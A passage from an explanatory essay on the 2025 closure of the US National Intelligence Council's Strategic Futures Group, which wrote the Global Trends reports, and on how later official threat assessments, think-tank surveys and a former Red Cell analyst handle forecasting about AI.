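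Its best forecast was about large technology companies. The National Intelligence Council wrote that they increasingly had resources, reach and influence to rival those of some states, and that their interests did not naturally align with national ones. In November 2026 investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, though market value is a poor measure of power because a company cannot tax or conscript anyone. Better evidence came later that month, when two leaders of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). One might have expected governments to take the lead on such a large question. Governments still have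 considerable power over these companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

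## The closure of the group and what is left of its work on AI

### The removals of May 2025

On the evening of 13 May 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, President Donald Trump's Director of National Intelligence, removed Mike Collins, the acting chair of the NIC and a specialist on East Asia, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, the lead author of the 2021 edition of Global Trends. Klepper (2025), in *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief*, reported for the Associated Press that each had more than 25 years of experience and had served presidents of both parties.

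Gabbard's office told the Associated Press that she had fired them because they opposed Trump, but it gave no examples. Officials also mentioned whistleblower complaints that accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda, according to Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025). As reported, those complaints did not concern Langan-Riekhof. In August ODNI wrote that Gabbard had removed the council's former leaders for leaking classified information to reporters, but it named nobody. These reasons could all be true, but ODNI gave no evidence for them that an outsider could check.

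Critics noted that the firings came a week after an open records request made public a council memo that found no coordination between Venezuela's government and the gang Tren de Aragua. Trump had claimed the opposite when he invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an old wartime law, to deport Venezuelans. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence for the firings, staff "can only conclude that their jobs are contingent on producing analysis" that suits the president.

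Some evidence supports his suspicion. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that in April Joe Kent, Gabbard's chief of staff, asked intelligence officials for "some rewriting" and more analytic work so that the Venezuela document would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS". Requests for more analysis are normal, but the intelligence community's rules on objectivity are supposed to prevent requests meant to keep a document from embarrassing the president.

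None of this was related to AI or the year 2040, but it left the council without its most senior veteran of Global Trends in the year the eighth edition was due. Gabbard also moved the council from its offices at the CIA to ODNI's buildings, which brought it closer to her.

### ODNI 2.0 and the charge of bias

The cuts reached the SFG on 20 August 2025, when Gabbard announced a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0". In its press release, ODNI (2025) promised to shrink by more than 40 percent by the end of the fiscal year and save over $700 million a year. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*, the staff had already fallen from nearly 2,000 in February to about 1,500, and the plan would cut it to about 1,300.

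Most of the units on Gabbard's list survived in some form. The NIC absorbed much of the work of three centres that dealt with foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, and the National Defense University was to take over programmes from the National Intelligence University. Gabbard closed the SFG outright, along with the External Research Council, a body of senior advisers created only in late 2024. Money doesn't seem to have been the main reason. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan gives estimates of the savings from the three centres and the university, ranging from $7 million to $40 million a year, but none for the SFG.

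ODNI explained the closure by writing that the SFG had "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for" and that members of the "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 Global Trends report and, according to ODNI, found that it broke professional analytic tradecraft standards to spread an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

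ODNI combined two charges here. The tradecraft standards are written rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires analysts, among other things, to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Anyone with the draft could check whether the SFG broke these rules, but ODNI did not name a standard, quote a sentence or identify the reviewers.

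Running counter to the president's priorities, however, does not break any standard. The same directive requires analysts to work independently of political considerations, so they must keep an honest forecast even if it is awkward for the White House. It is also hard to believe that the work ran counter to "all" of the president's priorities. One of Trump's priorities was keeping ahead of China in AI, and the SFG had described that contest in 2021 in terms that most of his officials would have accepted, so it would have had to reverse itself completely to contradict him on that subject.

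Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's former national security adviser, denied that Global Trends had ever pursued a political agenda and called Gabbard's remarks about its staff "offensive and wrong". He was not a neutral witness, since the SFG had worked under the administration he served in. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* repeated another explanation, which former officials had given the New York Times: warnings about climate change had become an obstacle for an administration that supports fossil fuels.

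The fullest reply came from Paul Pillar, a retired CIA analyst and former National Intelligence Officer. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, published in The National Interest, he wrote that the accusations sounded "nonsensical" to anyone who knew the earlier reports. He thought that, apart from work on narrow technical questions such as the range of a foreign gun, no intelligence product was further removed from current policy debates. Global Trends looked far ahead and identified problems without proposing solutions. This is a good argument about the series, but Pillar was reasoning from past editions rather than the draft, so he showed only that the charge was unlikely. A forecast can also be politically loaded without recommending anything, through its choice of which problems to describe.

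Gabbard's supporters could point to the council's history. Treverton, the chair for the 2017 edition, wrote in 2026 that his last work in government was supervising the report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, which Trump calls a hoax and ODNI now calls "manufactured". In 2020 he signed a letter suggesting that the story of Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian influence operation, and he stands by it. People who think both documents were partisan will distrust the office he ran. But he signed the letter years after leaving, and it is not evidence about a draft that other people wrote.

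Releasing the draft would settle much of this. For now, outsiders can't say what the SFG wrote about AI, because neither ODNI nor the former officials described any passage on the subject. Climate change is the only topic anyone has named as a cause of the trouble, and it isn't clear that those who named it had read the draft.

The gap matters more for AI than for most subjects. Population and migration forecasts from 2021 are still usable, but the SFG published its last forecast of AI about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The eighth edition would have been the first in the series to take account of the wide use of language models.

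### The council under three directors

Gabbard left in June 2026. Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, the head of a housing finance agency, who had no background in intelligence. By then about 20 people had left the NIC or lost their posts there, including senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). Will Ruger, the official who effectively led the council, was on administrative leave. It was unclear whether anyone would fill the vacancies.

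Some of the critics agreed that ODNI was too big. John Sipher, a former CIA station chief who has argued for abolishing it, objected to the way the administration was cutting it and to political interference. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, denied that there were mass firings and welcomed the return of 45 or 50 career officers to their home agencies. In 2025 he had proposed a cap of 650 on ODNI's full-time staff.

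The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a prosecutor and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as permanent director on 28 July 2026 by 51 votes to 47, with no Democrat in favour. Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026) reported that on the same day Pulte announced a fifth round of dismissals and a cut of about 30 percent in a matter of weeks. If he was counting from the 1,300 people Gabbard left behind, roughly 900 remained.

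By early December 2026 neither ODNI nor Congress had made any public move to restore the SFG, replace it or release the draft. Yet members of Congress do worry about the kind of danger that it was more or less the SFG's job to imagine in advance. At the end of August the House Intelligence Committee published a review of how well the government had learned the lessons of the September 2001 attacks. The committee warned that a failure of imagination about AI and other new technologies could lead to a comparable disaster, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

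In October Clayton took on a second role, leading the White House's discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. So the official responsible for impartial intelligence about AI now also helps to make AI policy. This might give the remaining analysts a more attentive reader, but it might also make them slower to write that the policy is failing.

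### AI in the Annual Threat Assessments

The Annual Threat Assessment is the main official document on AI that the intelligence agencies still publish. The NIC prepares it with the other agencies, and Congress requires it by law. Global Trends seems to have had no such requirement, which would explain why a director could end it with an announcement.

The 2025 and 2026 editions of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* treat AI quite differently. The comparison below draws on both editions and, for much of the 2026 text on AI, on Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

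| | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | Mostly inside the chapter on China | Its own section, beside quantum computing |
| China | "Almost certainly" has a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 | The "most capable competitor", spreading AI at scale at home and abroad |
| War | China pursues "intelligent weapons"; Russia uses AI against drones | AI has influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts; autonomy needs careful human engineering |
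| Propaganda | China's armed forces probably plan to use language models for fake news and false personas | No meaningful mention |
| Advice from outside government | The foreword credits foreign and external experts | The foreword credits only government bodies |

AI has clearly become more prominent in the US Annual Threat Assessment. According to BISI's commentary, *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, the 2026 edition was the first with a dedicated section on technology. The NIC called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", a long-term judgment in a document about the coming months. It also treated AI as strengthening many different threats, whereas a year earlier it had treated AI mainly as one of China's ambitions.

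The omission of the passages on propaganda is harder to defend on the evidence. In 2025 the council reported that pro-China groups had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, and it expected Beijing to do more of this as its AI improved. Nothing suggests that the practice stopped. Defense One notes that over the previous two years the administration and its party had dismantled much of the US effort against misinformation. The council may have dropped the subject because its readers no longer wanted to hear about it, though nobody has shown that it was ordered to.

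Both assessments deal "primarily" with the next year. The council sometimes looks further ahead, but when it reports China's goal for 2030, it does not work out what the world would be like if China reached it. A list of threats also has little room for slower effects, such as the loss of tax revenue that Fry's team expected in 2017. An official could learn from the 2026 assessment that AI already helps to choose targets in war, but would have to go back to the SFG's 2021 papers for a discussion of what happens to deterrence when every army has such systems.

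The relation between analysis and policy has also changed. The SFG had hoped to inform a president's strategy. Gabbard (2026) told the Senate that the latest assessment followed the structure of priorities already laid out, with the president's strategy as her starting point. That is reasonable for a yearly list of threats, since somebody has to decide the order, but an assessment arranged around a strategy is poorly suited to showing what the strategy left out.

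### Two surveys from outside government

Two think tanks have recently studied some of the years that an eighth Global Trends would have covered. The Atlantic Council in Washington, Burrows's former employer, regularly publishes a study of the next decade built around a survey of strategists and foresight specialists. The latest edition is *Global Foresight 2036*. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations in New York published a survey on AI and the balance of power by 2035.

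Questions with a date attached have one clear advantage over the SFG's scenarios, which is that people can check the answers in 2035 or 2036. But the results are easy to misread, because the share of respondents who expect something is not the probability that it will happen. Suppose that 70 percent of a panel expect China to overtake the United States in AI, and each of them puts the chance at 55 percent, while the other 30 percent put it at 5 percent. A headline saying that most of the experts expect China to win would be accurate, even though the panel's average estimate of the chance is only 40 percent.

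Surveys also record what people expect more easily than why. The SFG connected AI to ageing populations, public debt and relations between states. A survey that covers only AI and power leaves respondents to make those connections themselves. The Atlantic Council covers more subjects and has published scenarios alongside earlier surveys, so it comes closer to the old reports.

Neither organisation can make the agencies take part, though. With Global Trends, people with access to secrets could at least object when an outside expert was wrong. Both surveys also look only about ten years ahead, half as far as the 2021 edition. The shorter range may not be a great loss for AI, since the SFG's account of the technology had aged so badly after only five years.

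### Langan-Riekhof at the Hoover Institution

Langan-Riekhof has continued part of the work herself. She is now a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, where she studies how to identify and prepare for strategic surprises. On 24 September 2026 she and several co-authors published an article on the lessons of the CIA's Red Cell, a unit she once led. One co-author, Robert Ovelmen, was the unit's co-chief just after the September 2001 attacks.

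*Navigating a More Uncertain World*, which she and her colleagues published in The Cipher Brief in 2026, opens by saying that people are using new technologies in unexpected ways, "sparking debates about the unintended consequences for human existence". It adds that Americans can no longer "sit back and wait to be surprised". The opening doesn't name AI, but it is hard to think what else they could mainly have meant. In 2021 her group had given "runaway AI" only part of one sentence near the end of a chapter.

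The Red Cell worked in almost the opposite way from Global Trends. A few analysts wrote short, deliberately provocative papers, often by taking an unlikely idea and asking what would follow if it were true, and they did not need other agencies to agree. This approach has advantages for AI, because a small group can write about a new system within weeks, while a team that consults widely for years will probably be describing an older technology by the time it publishes. A small group could also consider the possibility that machines will match people before 2040.

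Such a unit costs little, and a director could set one up without waiting for Congress. But its readers must be willing to hear that they may be wrong. Langan-Riekhof lost her post a week after the public learned that her council had contradicted the president about a Venezuelan gang, and analysts who remember that may hesitate to volunteer.
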